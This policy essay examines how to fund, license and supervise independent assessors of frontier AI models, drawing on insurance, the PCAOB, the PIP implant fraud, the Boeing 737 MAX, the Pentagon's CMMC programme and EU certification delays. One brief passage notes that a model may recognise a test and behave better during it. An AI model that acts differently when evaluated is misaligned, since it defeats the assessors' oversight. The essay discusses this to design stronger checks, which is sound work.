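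A post by the same institute, also known as LawAI, explains why insurers tend to reduce risk as well as price it. Safer customers let them charge lower premiums and win business, and once they have sold a policy, every accident they prevent saves them money. Car insurers, for example, pay for safety training and monitor how people drive. Its author works for a start-up that prices AI risk, so he has a stake in the idea, but the reasoning is standard economics.

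Nuclear power also offers a good precedent. Reddy describes how the American nuclear insurers' own engineers inspect plants independently, build risk models and recommend improvements. All the operators share liability for losses above the private insurance, and a government backstop covers still larger losses.

Critics of the idea have two main replies. One is that insurers can't price the risk. They set car premiums from millions of past accidents, but no frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale these laws are meant to prevent. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, who are among the strongest supporters of AI insurance, concede in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that insurers who can't model a technology's risks can't effectively reward good behaviour.

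Insurers disagree about how far this applies to AI. *The coverage gap*, an article in the newsletter AI Central, describes some carriers trying to exclude AI from their policies while specialists write new ones. The insurer QBE covers fines under the EU AI Act if the customer can show that it complies with the Act's governance rules. A fine is much easier to insure than a bioweapons attack because it has a known maximum and a regulator decides when it is due.

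CSIS, a Washington think tank, blames insurers' retreat from AI mostly on missing information in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, and insurers never built the means to verify their customers' security. CSIS proposes that licensed IVOs supply the information for AI. That seems right, but it means insurance can't replace the assessors. It gives them a different client, and insurers can't start until there are assessors to hire.

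The other reply is that the losses may exceed any insurer's capital. Suppose Larch's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and Larch's policy pays out at most $1 billion. The expected loss is $100 million a year in total, but only $1 million for the insurer. A safeguard that costs $5 million a year and halves the risk would be well worth having, because it would cut the total expected loss by $50 million a year. But it would save the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer has no financial reason to insist on it.

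Several proposals try to bring in more capital:

- Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, wants a mutual insurer for frontier AI, which would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Each developer's money would be at stake if another had an accident, so they would have a reason to watch each other. They would also have a shared interest in keeping the standards affordable.
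- AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a separate company and receive regular payments from the developer. If a defined catastrophe happens, the investors lose money and it becomes available to cover losses. Regulators could make a minimum amount of such cover a condition of a developer's licence.
- Trout (2024) would leave out the insurers and have government cover disasters directly. Developers of models above a computing threshold would have to join and pay a fee based on their risk.

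Government has far more money than any insurer, but officials would still need assessors to tell them what to charge each developer. Trout acknowledges that even government couldn't pay for a disaster that threatened humanity's existence, so the prospect of paying wouldn't give it a reason to prevent one.

Compulsory insurance makes most sense for damage an insurer could pay for, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a few companies. For the catastrophes the FRONTIER Act addresses, a levy with independent assignment of assessors is probably better, because nobody has to price the risk. A country could have both, and the insurers could then read the assessors' reports.

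### Funding assessors before they have clients

None of these models pays a new assessor while it waits for its first job. In the earlier example of the FRONTIER Act's timetable, developers have 27 months after the bill becomes law to hire an IVO. A team of ten formed when the bill became law would cost $5 million a year on the assumptions above, so it could spend $11.25 million before any developer had to hire an IVO.

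Large accounting and testing firms could cover this from their other business, which gives them an advantage unrelated to their skill in testing frontier models. Small specialists mostly rely on donations, and Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic support for assessors unpredictable and insufficient. They have few other sources of money because investors are hesitant and Britain's assurance fund has been delayed. A specialist that runs short of money may turn to developers for consulting work, which would give it a conflict of interest before its first official assessment.

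The simplest solution is to start the levy when the law passes instead of when the assessments begin. The fund could pay four teams to recruit, build tests and practise on already released models. That would cost $20 million a year, or $4 million for each of the five developers. Contracts should last two or three years, so that a team that upsets someone in its first year still has time to prove itself. The FRONTIER Act's narrow powers to charge fees probably don't cover this levy, so Congress would have to add it to the bill.

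Some of the money would go to teams that later fail the licensing test. If half failed, the fund would waste about $10 million a year, which is cheap if the fund brings the first competent assessors into the market even a few months sooner.

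## Supervising assessors and recognising failure

An assessor with a licence and a fair contract may still do poor work, and a developer has little reason to complain about a lenient report, so somebody else has to keep checking the assessor. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which opened in 2003, does this for company auditors.

### The supervisor's tools

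Suppose Tern, the imaginary assessor, gave Larch a clean report in March. In June the supervisor picks that assessment from a list of Tern's recent work and asks for the whole file, including test logs, interview notes and drafts. If Tern wrote that Larch's filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, the file should show which requests Tern tried and what the filter did.

A well-documented test can still be weak, so the supervisor should also repeat some of the work on the exact version of the model that Tern examined. Because repeating tests costs far more than reviewing files, a sensible supervisor would review most files and repeat only the tests behind the most important conclusions.

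Complaints can reveal problems that neither method would catch, such as a manager telling Tern's engineers to stop testing early. But outsiders rarely know enough to complain, as New York City found with its hiring audits. The best informants are employees of the assessor and the developer, who need a confidential way to report and protection from dismissal.

When the supervisor finds bad work, it can publish the finding, though this might attract developers looking for an easy assessor. It can also fine the assessor, and the fine has to exceed what the assessor saved by skipping the work. Suspension is stronger but hard to use while assessors are scarce. The supervisor therefore also needs smaller penalties, such as barring one person from assessments or having a second team check everything the assessor signs for a year.

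Courts can add to the pressure by letting injured people sue a careless assessor. The FRONTIER Act would remove most of that threat, which leaves more for the supervisor to do.

### How the PCAOB started

Congress created the PCAOB after a series of accounting scandals. Enron, an energy company, had hidden huge debts, and WorldCom, a telecoms company, had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, had audited both. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in the Enron case, and the firm went out of business in August 2002. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction.

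US auditors largely supervised themselves until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 put a private non-profit board in charge, under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. The SEC was divided over the board's first appointments, and GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2002) looked into allegations that the SEC's chairman had withheld information about whether the board's new chairman was suitable.

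The board still moved quickly. GAO dates its appointment to October 2002, PCAOB's *The First 500 Days* gives the dates of the SEC's declaration and the registration deadline, and PCAOB's *Board Releases Reports on 2003 Limited Inspections of Big Four Accounting Firms* (2004) covers the first inspections and reports:

| Date | Step | Months after the Act |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2002 | The SEC appoints the first board | 3 |
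| 25 April 2003 | The SEC declares the board ready to do its job | 9 |
| June 2003 | Limited inspections of the four largest firms begin | 10–11 |
| 22 October 2003 | Unregistered US firms may no longer audit public companies | 15 |
| 26 August 2004 | The board publishes its first inspection reports | 25 |

The board had registered 598 firms by the October deadline, according to the SEC Historical Society. For the first inspections, a team of 20 looked at only four audits at each of the four largest firms, which had agreed to take part before the law required it. The team still found significant problems the auditors had missed, the PCAOB announced. An AI supervisor could start the same way, by inspecting voluntary assessments before any official ones exist.

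But the PCAOB was supervising a profession that already existed. About 700 firms were auditing public companies in January 2003, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Four Top Accounting Watchdog's List*. The board adopted the profession's own auditing standards as interim rules at a single meeting in April 2003 and hired former partners of the big firms to design and lead the inspections. An AI supervisor would have few assessors to inspect, no agreed standard to inspect them against and hardly any retired experts to hire. The PCAOB's 25 months is therefore a poor guide to how soon an AI scheme would work, although a supervisor with five assessors could skip much of the work of registering hundreds.

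### Who pays for the PCAOB

Public companies pay most of the cost through a compulsory fee based on their market value. A $20 million loan from the Treasury covered the start-up costs, and the board repaid it within months. In the first year the 1,000 largest companies paid about 87% of the fees, while 62% of companies paid $1,000 or less.

The PCAOB doesn't depend on the auditors for money or on Congress for a yearly budget. It can also pay well. Board members have defended the high salaries as necessary to attract people who can stand up to the profession, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The ‘To Do List’ was the statute*. The same levy that pays AI assessors could pay their supervisor on similar terms.

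The weak point is that the SEC has to approve the PCAOB's budget. It approved $362.1 million for 2026, a 9.4% cut (Ho, 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*). The board has since set a $350 million budget for 2027, which was awaiting SEC approval in late November (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

### How a PCAOB inspection works

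The inspectors choose which audits to examine, some at random and some because they look risky, and the firm has no say. They read the auditors' working papers and interview the team. If they suspect a fault, they discuss it with the firm and then put it in writing, and the firm can reply before the board decides whether to include it in the report.

The most serious findings go into Part I.A of the report, which covers cases where the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The company's accounts may still be correct. As PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* explains, inspectors often can't tell whether they are, because they have no direct access to the company's managers or books. The PCAOB can also refer cases to its enforcement division, which can seek fines, suspensions and bans.

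The board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months. The threat of publication seems to work, but slowly. The board first published such criticisms of one of the four largest firms in 2011. James Doty, the board's chairman at the time, told the SEC Historical Society that firms then stopped quibbling and focused on fixing the faults.

Several of these rules would not work for frontier AI. The PCAOB inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies, and most others at least once every three years. No AI assessor will have that many clients, so each could go three years without an inspection. In that time, a developer releasing a model every three months would release 12. Inspection reports have typically taken six months to a year, which is also too slow. The PCAOB replaces clients' names with labels such as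 "Issuer A", but with only five developers, readers could guess which one was meant. An AI supervisor would also need direct access to developers' models to repeat tests.

### Why deficiency rates fell

The Big Four accounting firms audit about 80% of the US stock market by value. Their Part I.A deficiency rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. In 2025 it fell to 8%. The rate across all inspected firms fell from 38% to 23% that year, as Jha reports in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (2026). Inspectors choose many audits because they are risky, so these rates overstate how common deficiencies are across all audits.

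*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), an essay on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues that the latest fall may reflect softer inspections. It puts the odds that the Big Four improved by chance at 1 in 14,000, and the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%. Under the second Trump administration, the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Firms can ask the board to remove a finding before publication, and can then appeal to the SEC. The board finished its report on EY two months after those on Deloitte and KPMG, which the essay says might be a sign of such a challenge, though it calls this speculation.

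There is evidence on the other side. The acting chair was already reporting fewer faults in September 2025 (Bloomberg Law's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator*, 2025), months before the new members arrived. The fault rate at small American firms, which have much less political influence, also fell, from 53% to 32%. However, a global survey of audit regulators found slightly more problems in 2025 than in 2024 (Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*), so a worldwide improvement can't explain the American one.

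Some of the improvement is probably real, but outsiders can't tell how much because the draft findings are secret. An AI supervisor should publish how many findings its inspectors proposed, how many its leaders dropped, and why.

### The PCAOB's weaker position

The House of Representatives voted in 2025 to abolish the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision from the bill. The board's chair, Erica Williams, was forced out that July. In 2025, the board completed 28 auditing cases before Williams left and five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. Demetrios Logothetis, a retired EY executive, has chaired the board since February 2026.

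The PCAOB's new board has proposed dropping a rule that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). It also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026). Logothetis wants inspectors to use firms' own internal assessments to find risky audits. That could let them inspect more audits, but it would give firms some influence over which ones they choose.

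The board also plans to focus enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. That makes some sense for accounting, but a supervisor of catastrophic AI risk can't wait for damage to occur before it enforces the rules.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI, whose standards the government would approve. The PCAOB's early years support the idea, but its recent history suggests that the law should also protect the supervisor's budget and make its leaders hard to dismiss.

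*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) recommends a larger role for government, based on a study of nine high-risk industries. Public bodies would take a direct part in the most safety-critical model tests, and private firms would do most governance and security audits under public oversight. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues think this could take hundreds of public employees in the US or the EU. A supervisor that runs such tests would also be better at recognising a bad test.

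### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold breast implants worldwide. European law required a notified body, a private certifier designated by a government, to approve PIP's quality system, and PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland. TÜV approved PIP's procedures and its product description, which specified medical-grade silicone, but PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone.

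TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so PIP's staff could hide the evidence. TÜV never tested an implant or examined PIP's business records. Comparing the amount of approved silicone PIP bought with the number of implants it made could have exposed the fraud. French inspectors discovered the industrial silicone in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants.

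TÜV maintains that PIP deceived it, and the courts disagreed about whether that was a sufficient defence. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not meet the rules. The court left compensation to national law.

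Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected one patient's claim in 2017 but ruled in another case in 2020 that a notified body could in principle owe patients damages. In France, a Toulon court held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that in 2015, and the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent in 2021 after a further appeal. Lawsuits that take a decade do little to keep assessors careful. The EU has since required notified bodies to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years.

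### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets approved employees of aircraft makers do much of its certification work. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. Two new 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, faulty data from a single sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

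Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign aviation experts, found in October 2019 that Boeing had not kept the certification documents up to date and that FAA staff never had complete information about the system. It also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its own employees who did certification work for the FAA.

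The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in September 2020 that some of these employees had known about safety problems and not told the FAA. In one simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, and Boeing recorded that such a delay could be catastrophic. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they had experienced undue pressure. The committee also described cases where FAA managers overruled their own specialists in favour of Boeing.

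In February 2021 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general likewise blamed weaknesses in how the FAA certified aircraft and delegated work. The FAA had kept its legal authority over the 737 MAX, but its staff lacked the information to use that authority well.

### Faults that could recur with AI assessors

The PIP fraud would be easy to repeat in AI. A developer could show its assessor a well-protected version of a model and sell a different one, or hide a risky internal model, especially if visits are announced. The assessor needs to take unannounced samples from the service customers use and compare the developer's computing records with its list of models, much as TÜV could have compared PIP's silicone purchases with its implant production.

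AI assessors can compare digital fingerprints to check whether two copies of a model are identical, whereas a certifier such as TÜV has to cut open an implant to see what is inside. But matching fingerprints do not reveal a changed filter or system prompt, and a model may recognise a test and behave better during it.

The Boeing faults could recur wherever an assessor relies on the developer's staff for evidence. If Larch weakens a filter after Tern has reviewed it, and nobody updates the file, Tern's report will describe an outdated version of the product. Evaluators who work inside AI companies could also face pressure like that on Boeing's authorised employees, though having a separate employer gives them some protection. Changes that look small can matter a great deal, yet Boeing certified the MAX as a version of the older 737, and the EU's code of practice lets developers skip outside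 evaluation of a model similar to one already proved safe.

Failures in these industries were easier to see than they might be in AI. Two similar crashes within five months led regulators to ground the 737 MAX, and surgeons could see ruptured implants. A dangerous weakness in a model might leave no trace until someone exploited it, so a supervisor of AI assessors has to rely more on its own tests.

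### Signs of a failing market

A supervisor should worry if assessors report almost no adverse findings, but only after enough assessments. If a careful assessor would find a serious fault in one assessment out of five, it would still have a 41% chance (0.8^4) of finding none in four independent assessments. The chance of finding none in twenty assessments across the market would be only about 1% (0.8^20). The supervisor has to count faults that the developer fixed before the final report, or good assessors will look lenient.

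Developers may have good reasons to change assessors, such as price or an assessor's lack of biologists. The supervisor should therefore compare how often developers leave an assessor after a critical report with how often they leave after a clean one. American public companies already have to disclose a change of auditor and any recent disagreements with the old one, which must state in a letter whether it agrees with the company's account. AI developers could follow the same rule when they change assessors.

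Reports that repeat the developer's text are another warning sign. Some copying is harmless, such as quoting a description of the filter. Copied conclusions are more serious, especially if the file contains no test to support them.

A serious incident soon after a clean report may mean that the assessor missed a fault, the model changed later or the problem was outside the assessment's scope. Catastrophes should be too rare to provide enough data, so the supervisor also needs reports of smaller incidents and near misses.

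People will move between assessors, developers and the supervisor because so few have the right skills. In accounting, KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and used leaked lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine to improve those files before the inspections. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. A supervisor should therefore track its own staff as closely as everyone else's and keep its inspection plans to a small group.

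| Warning sign | Data the supervisor must collect |
|---|---|
| Almost no adverse findings | Every fault found, including those fixed before the final report; results of repeated tests and of tests with planted faults |
| Developers switch after criticism | Start and end dates of every contract, the result of each assessment, and separate explanations from the developer and the old assessor |
| Reports repeat company text | The developer's submissions, all drafts with their edit history, and the test logs behind each conclusion |
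| Incidents follow clean reports | Incident and near-miss reports with dates and exact model versions; the scope of each assessment and any later changes to the model |
| Staff move between both sides | Names of everyone on each assessment, their past employers, job offers and shares, and where they work for two years afterwards |

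## Slow starts: defence cybersecurity and European medical devices

The PCAOB could start inspecting within a year because the auditors it supervised already existed. The US Defense Department had no existing assessors to rely on when it began planning in 2019 to have private firms check its contractors' cybersecurity. In July 2026, it suspended the requirement four months before the checks were due to begin. The European Union had experienced certifiers for medical devices, but its new rules required all of them to qualify again, and manufacturers have until the end of 2028 to finish moving to those rules.

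### The Pentagon's plan for private assessors

Defence contractors hold a lot of sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical details of weapons. The Pentagon has long required them to protect it by following 110 security requirements written by NIST, but contractors assessed their own compliance. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that they did not consistently follow the rules. That December, Congress ordered a new framework by 1 February 2020, and the Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC).

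Under CMMC, a contractor that handles sensitive defence information would have to pass an assessment by an approved private firm every three years. The Pentagon chose private firms because it has more than 200,000 contractors. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2021) reports that the Pentagon concluded government could never carry out the thousands of assessments needed each year. This argument is much weaker for frontier AI, where a government team might have only five companies to visit.

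### The first assessors and the redesign

The Pentagon published its first standard in January 2020. A new non-profit, now called the Cyber AB, was founded the same month to approve the assessors. Its contract pays it nothing, so it has to raise its own money, partly from the fees of the assessors it approves. This saves public money but gives the Cyber AB a financial reason to approve more firms.

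An interim rule took effect on 30 November 2020 and began a five-year pilot. The Pentagon planned to include the certification requirement in up to 15 purchases in the first year, rising to 479 in the fifth. It included the requirement in no purchases in the first year, partly because of delays in approving assessors. Cyber AB announced the first approved assessor in mid-2021, about a year and a half after it was founded.

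Contractors meanwhile complained about the standard's cost and complexity. About three-quarters of them are small businesses, and the standard had five levels and 171 security practices, many of them on top of the NIST requirements. On 4 November 2021 the Pentagon announced a simpler version with three levels. Companies with the least sensitive information would assess themselves, and private assessors would check only the 110 NIST requirements. The Pentagon also suspended the pilot and started writing new rules.

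Completing the rules took much longer than finding the first assessor. The Pentagon proposed the main rule in December 2023, 25 months after announcing the redesign, and published the final version in October 2024. A second rule, needed to put the requirement into contracts, took effect on 10 November 2025. HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review* describes the programme as largely on hold from 2022 through much of 2024.

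| Date | Step | Approved assessor firms |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | First standard published; accreditation body founded | 0 |
| 30 November 2020 | Interim rule takes effect; pilot begins | 0 |
| Mid-2021 | First assessor approved | 1 |
| 4 November 2021 | Redesign announced; pilot suspended | Few |
| September 2023 | New rules still unpublished | 48 |
| 16 December 2024 | Main rule takes effect | More than 50 |
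| 10 November 2025 | Contracts start to require self-assessments | 92 (December) |
| April 2026 | Seven months before third-party assessments are due to begin | 103 |
| 13 July 2026 | Third-party requirement suspended | 103 (May) |

The 48 firms approved by September 2023 had no compulsory assessments to carry out. They had paid fees, bought insurance and secured their own computer systems for a market that Congress had asked for almost four years earlier. An AI assessor licensed before there was demand would be in the same position.

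### What the inspector general found in the files

A firm had to meet 12 requirements before it could assess anyone. The Cyber AB handled ten, including a credit check, a review of foreign ownership, an interview, proof of insurance and evidence that the firm had qualified assessors. The Pentagon handled the other two. It ran its own background check, and government assessors put each applicant through the same cybersecurity assessment it wanted to perform on others.

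The last step is worth copying for AI assessors, but every applicant had to go through one government team. In December 2025, 14 firms were waiting for that team and another 14 had passed but were awaiting approval. Summit 7's *Monthly Cyber AB Town Hall Recap January* warned that a lapse in federal funding could delay the screening and approval of new assessors, though existing ones could keep working.

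The slow process wasn't especially careful. For the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025), auditors examined the files of 11 of the 48 approved firms and found faults in all 11:

- The Cyber AB had no signed agreement or code of conduct for two firms. Its chief executive said the documents might have gone missing when it changed computer systems.
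- The Cyber AB approved four firms without verifying that their quality control leads held the required certificates. Pentagon officials had explained this requirement only verbally, and the Cyber AB's chief executive didn't think the leads needed technical skills.
- The Cyber AB had not properly verified that any of the 11 firms had both a certified assessor and a certified quality lead. When a firm said that these people were on its staff, the Cyber AB asked for a work email address and accepted it if it matched the firm's usual format.

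The inspector general's auditors also watched the government team assess three applicants. They concluded that two should have failed because neither fully met a rule about disabling unused accounts. The government team had reasoned that one of the two, which had only two employees, would hardly need the rule.

The 11 files were not a random sample, most of these faults concern paperwork, and none proves that a firm did bad assessments. But an email address can't establish that an applicant had someone competent to do the work, which was the purpose of the staff check. The Pentagon had no process of its own for checking the Cyber AB's decisions and planned to rely on the Cyber AB's compliance with ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditors. The inspector general objected that the standard would not ensure that the Cyber AB and the two Pentagon offices each did their part.

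### Certified contractors and the number who needed it

The Pentagon expected roughly 80,000 companies to need a third-party assessment (Poireault, *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors*, 2026). By April 2026, assessors had issued about 1,100 certificates (PJR, *CMMC April 2026 Town Hall Update*, 2026), enough for 1.4% of those companies.

The total in February had been 896, according to Elevate Consult's *CMMC Town Hall Reveals Critical Level 2 Updates for Defense Contractors*, so assessors were issuing about 100 certificates a month. A certificate lasts three years, so keeping 80,000 companies certified would require 80,000 ÷ 36, or about 2,200, a month. Each of the 103 firms would have to go from roughly one assessment a month to more than 21. The Pentagon planned to phase in the requirement contract by contract, so it didn't need that rate at once, but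 assessors were still very far from reaching it.

Experts disagreed about whether the shortage was of assessors or of contractors willing to hire them. Those interviewed in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) complained of long waits and high costs and wanted thousands of assessors. But Summit 7, which sells compliance services to contractors, argued in *We Predicted 2026. Here's What We Got Right (and Wrong) About CMMC* (2026) that assessment capacity was growing faster than demand. It noted that the Pentagon hadn't expected 2,600 certificates until the end of 2027, and predicted that assessors would issue that many a year early.

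The figures mostly support Summit 7. The programme had 633 certified individual assessors in December 2025, and 110 assessments were under way two months later. That is nearly six assessors per assessment, far more than a small contractor should need, although many assessors may have had other jobs. If about 110 assessments are under way at any time and assessors finish about 100 a month, the average assessment takes a little over a month, not counting the time a contractor spends preparing or waiting for a start date.

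Most contractors were not ready for an assessment. Poireault cites an October 2025 survey in which only 1% felt fully prepared. Yet contractors had passed 269 of the 277 assessments completed by July 2025, or 97%, according to ISI Defense's *Cyber AB Monthly Data* (2025). The most likely reason is that contractors paid for an assessment only once they expected to pass, but lenient assessors would produce the same figure. The Pentagon would have had to repeat some assessments to find out which explanation was right.

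There were enough assessors for the contractors who came forward, but far too few for the number who would eventually need an assessment under the rules. Contractors had little reason to come forward early, because a company that waited might never have to pay for an assessment. The Pentagon had already redesigned the programme once and missed its own deadlines, and official estimates of the cost of an assessment ran from about $4,000 for the simplest type to almost $118,000.

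### The suspension of July 2026

On 13 July 2026 the department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, suspended the third-party requirement due on 10 November, so contractors who waited were right to do so, at least for now. The department's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) attributes the suspension to "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens" and says the programme was driving innovative companies out of defence work. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, reports that officials were told to remove the requirement from existing contracts as well as new ones.

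Contractors still have to protect sensitive information. They assess themselves, and the government does some assessments too, much as in 2019.

The department set up a task force to review the whole programme within 60 days. It received more than 1,100 responses, over half in favour of the pause (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, criticised CMMC for checking a contractor's security at a single point in time. Her criticism is fair and applies equally to an annual audit of an AI developer. But it is an argument for more frequent checks, and a self-assessment every three years has the same weakness as an outside assessment every three years.

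*RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October. Many contractors are continuing despite the pause. In a survey by Redspin, a firm that sells assessments, most respondents either had a certificate or were still working towards one (MeriTalk, *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*). The assessors have lost their guaranteed demand, and in December one of them, a Florida firm, sued the Pentagon, alleging that it had bypassed public rulemaking (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*).

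Four months before the suspension, GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) warned that the Pentagon had no plan for a shortage of private assessors. Officials told GAO that they hadn't assessed such risks because the causes were outside the department's control, and that they could waive the requirement if necessary. GAO replied that waivers wouldn't fix a shortage and that using them often could undermine the programme. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, has no waiver for a developer that can't find an assessor. A sensible law would allow waivers but make each one temporary, public and conditional on some other check.

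### Europe's medical device certifiers start again

The EU's Medical Device Regulation was partly a response to the PIP breast implant scandal. It requires better clinical evidence from manufacturers and more expertise from notified bodies, which approve all but the lowest-risk devices. More than 50 notified bodies were working under the old rules, and each had to be designated again before it could issue certificates under the new ones.

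To become a notified body, a certifier applies to the authority in its own country, which reviews the application. A joint team with experts from the European Commission and other member states then visits the applicant. The applicant has to correct any faults the team finds, and the national authority makes the final decision after the other countries have given their opinion. This makes it hard for one lenient country to approve a weak certifier, but each application takes up the time of scarce experts from several governments.

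The regulation entered into force in May 2017, and notified bodies could apply from that November. BSI's British arm was the first to be designated, in January 2019, 14 months after applications opened. BSI was one of the largest and most experienced certifiers in Europe, so the process probably could not have gone much faster.

| Date | Step | Designated notified bodies |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | The regulation enters into force | 0 |
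| November 2017 | Notified bodies can apply | 0 |
| January 2019 | First designation | 1 |
| April 2020 | EU postpones the regulation by a year, to 26 May 2021 | Not enough for the original date |
| 26 May 2021 | The regulation applies | 20 |
| January 2023 | Commission proposes more time for existing devices | 36 |
| 2025 | Transition continues | About 50 |

The EU attributed the 2020 postponement to the pandemic, which had overwhelmed hospitals and manufacturers, but the extra year was badly needed anyway. Brexit also removed the British notified bodies from the system, including BSI, the first to be designated, though BSI's Dutch arm could continue.

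In May 2021, four years after the regulation entered into force, only 20 notified bodies were ready to do the work that more than 50 had done before. Each review also took longer because the regulation requires more evidence. MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' trade association, reported in 2022 that certification typically took 13 to 18 months, about twice as long as under the old rules. The association had an interest in showing that the system was failing, but the Commission's figures were also alarming.

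### Extending the deadline for existing devices

The EU had allowed most devices with certificates under the old rules to stay on sale until May 2024 at the latest. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications for new certificates and notified bodies had issued just under 2,000. At that rate, they expected to have issued about 7,000 by the deadline, while more than 20,000 old certificates were due to expire.

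The Commission proposed an extension on 6 January 2023, and the Parliament and the member states adopted it on 15 March. Higher-risk devices now have until the end of 2027 and most others until the end of 2028. The regulation entered into force in 2017, so the start-up lag will be more than eleven years if everyone meets the new dates. The EU has also repeatedly extended the deadlines in its separate regulation on diagnostic tests, such as blood tests.

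Manufacturers were partly to blame for the queue. Many renewed their old certificates shortly before the new rules applied, which was legal and gave them up to three more years. Others submitted incomplete files. The 2023 extension discouraged delay much better than the earlier one, because manufacturers could keep a device on sale only if they applied for a new certificate by May 2024 and signed a contract with a notified body by September 2024.

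The delays hurt patients in two ways. First, some manufacturers planned to withdraw products, especially those with few buyers, rather than pay to certify them again. Paediatric cardiologists warned that they could lose the balloon catheters they use on newborns with certain heart defects. Only a few children need these each year, so sales may not cover the cost of certification. Second, extending the deadlines kept devices on sale that nobody had checked against the stricter standard, even though the regulation was passed to require those checks.

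An old certificate still gave some assurance, because a notified body had examined the device under the earlier rules. A frontier model released while an assurance system is still starting up might have had no outside check.

### The AI Act's notified bodies and postponed dates

The EU AI Act uses the same kind of certifier, a notified body, to check some "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, policing and medical devices. Notified bodies don't check general-purpose models like the ones frontier developers train, which fall under separate rules and the voluntary code of practice.

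Most developers of stand-alone high-risk systems may check their own compliance. The main exception is biometrics, such as face recognition, where developers can avoid a notified body only if they follow official European standards for the Act's requirements. AI inside a regulated product, such as a medical scanner, goes through that product's usual certification, so it depends on the same overworked notified bodies.

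In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards organisations to write the necessary standards by April 2025, covering ten subjects that include risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The organisations missed the deadline, and the first draft to reach public consultation, on quality management, was not released for comment until October 2025. The lack of standards makes assessors' work harder. It also increases the need for assessors, because without the standards every developer of a biometric system has to use a notified body.

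The original timetable also left too little time to approve the notified bodies. The AI Act's rules on designating them took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the first high-risk duties were due to begin. The first designation under the Medical Device Regulation had taken 14 months, even though the applicant had decades of experience with the product. Several countries were also late in naming the authority that would handle applications.

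In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, citing the missing standards and the slow designation of authorities and notified bodies. Few if any notified bodies had been designated under the Act by then. The Commission wanted the duties to start once standards and other support were ready, with a final date in case they never were. The Parliament and the member states preferred certainty and agreed in 2026 to use fixed dates instead:

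| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

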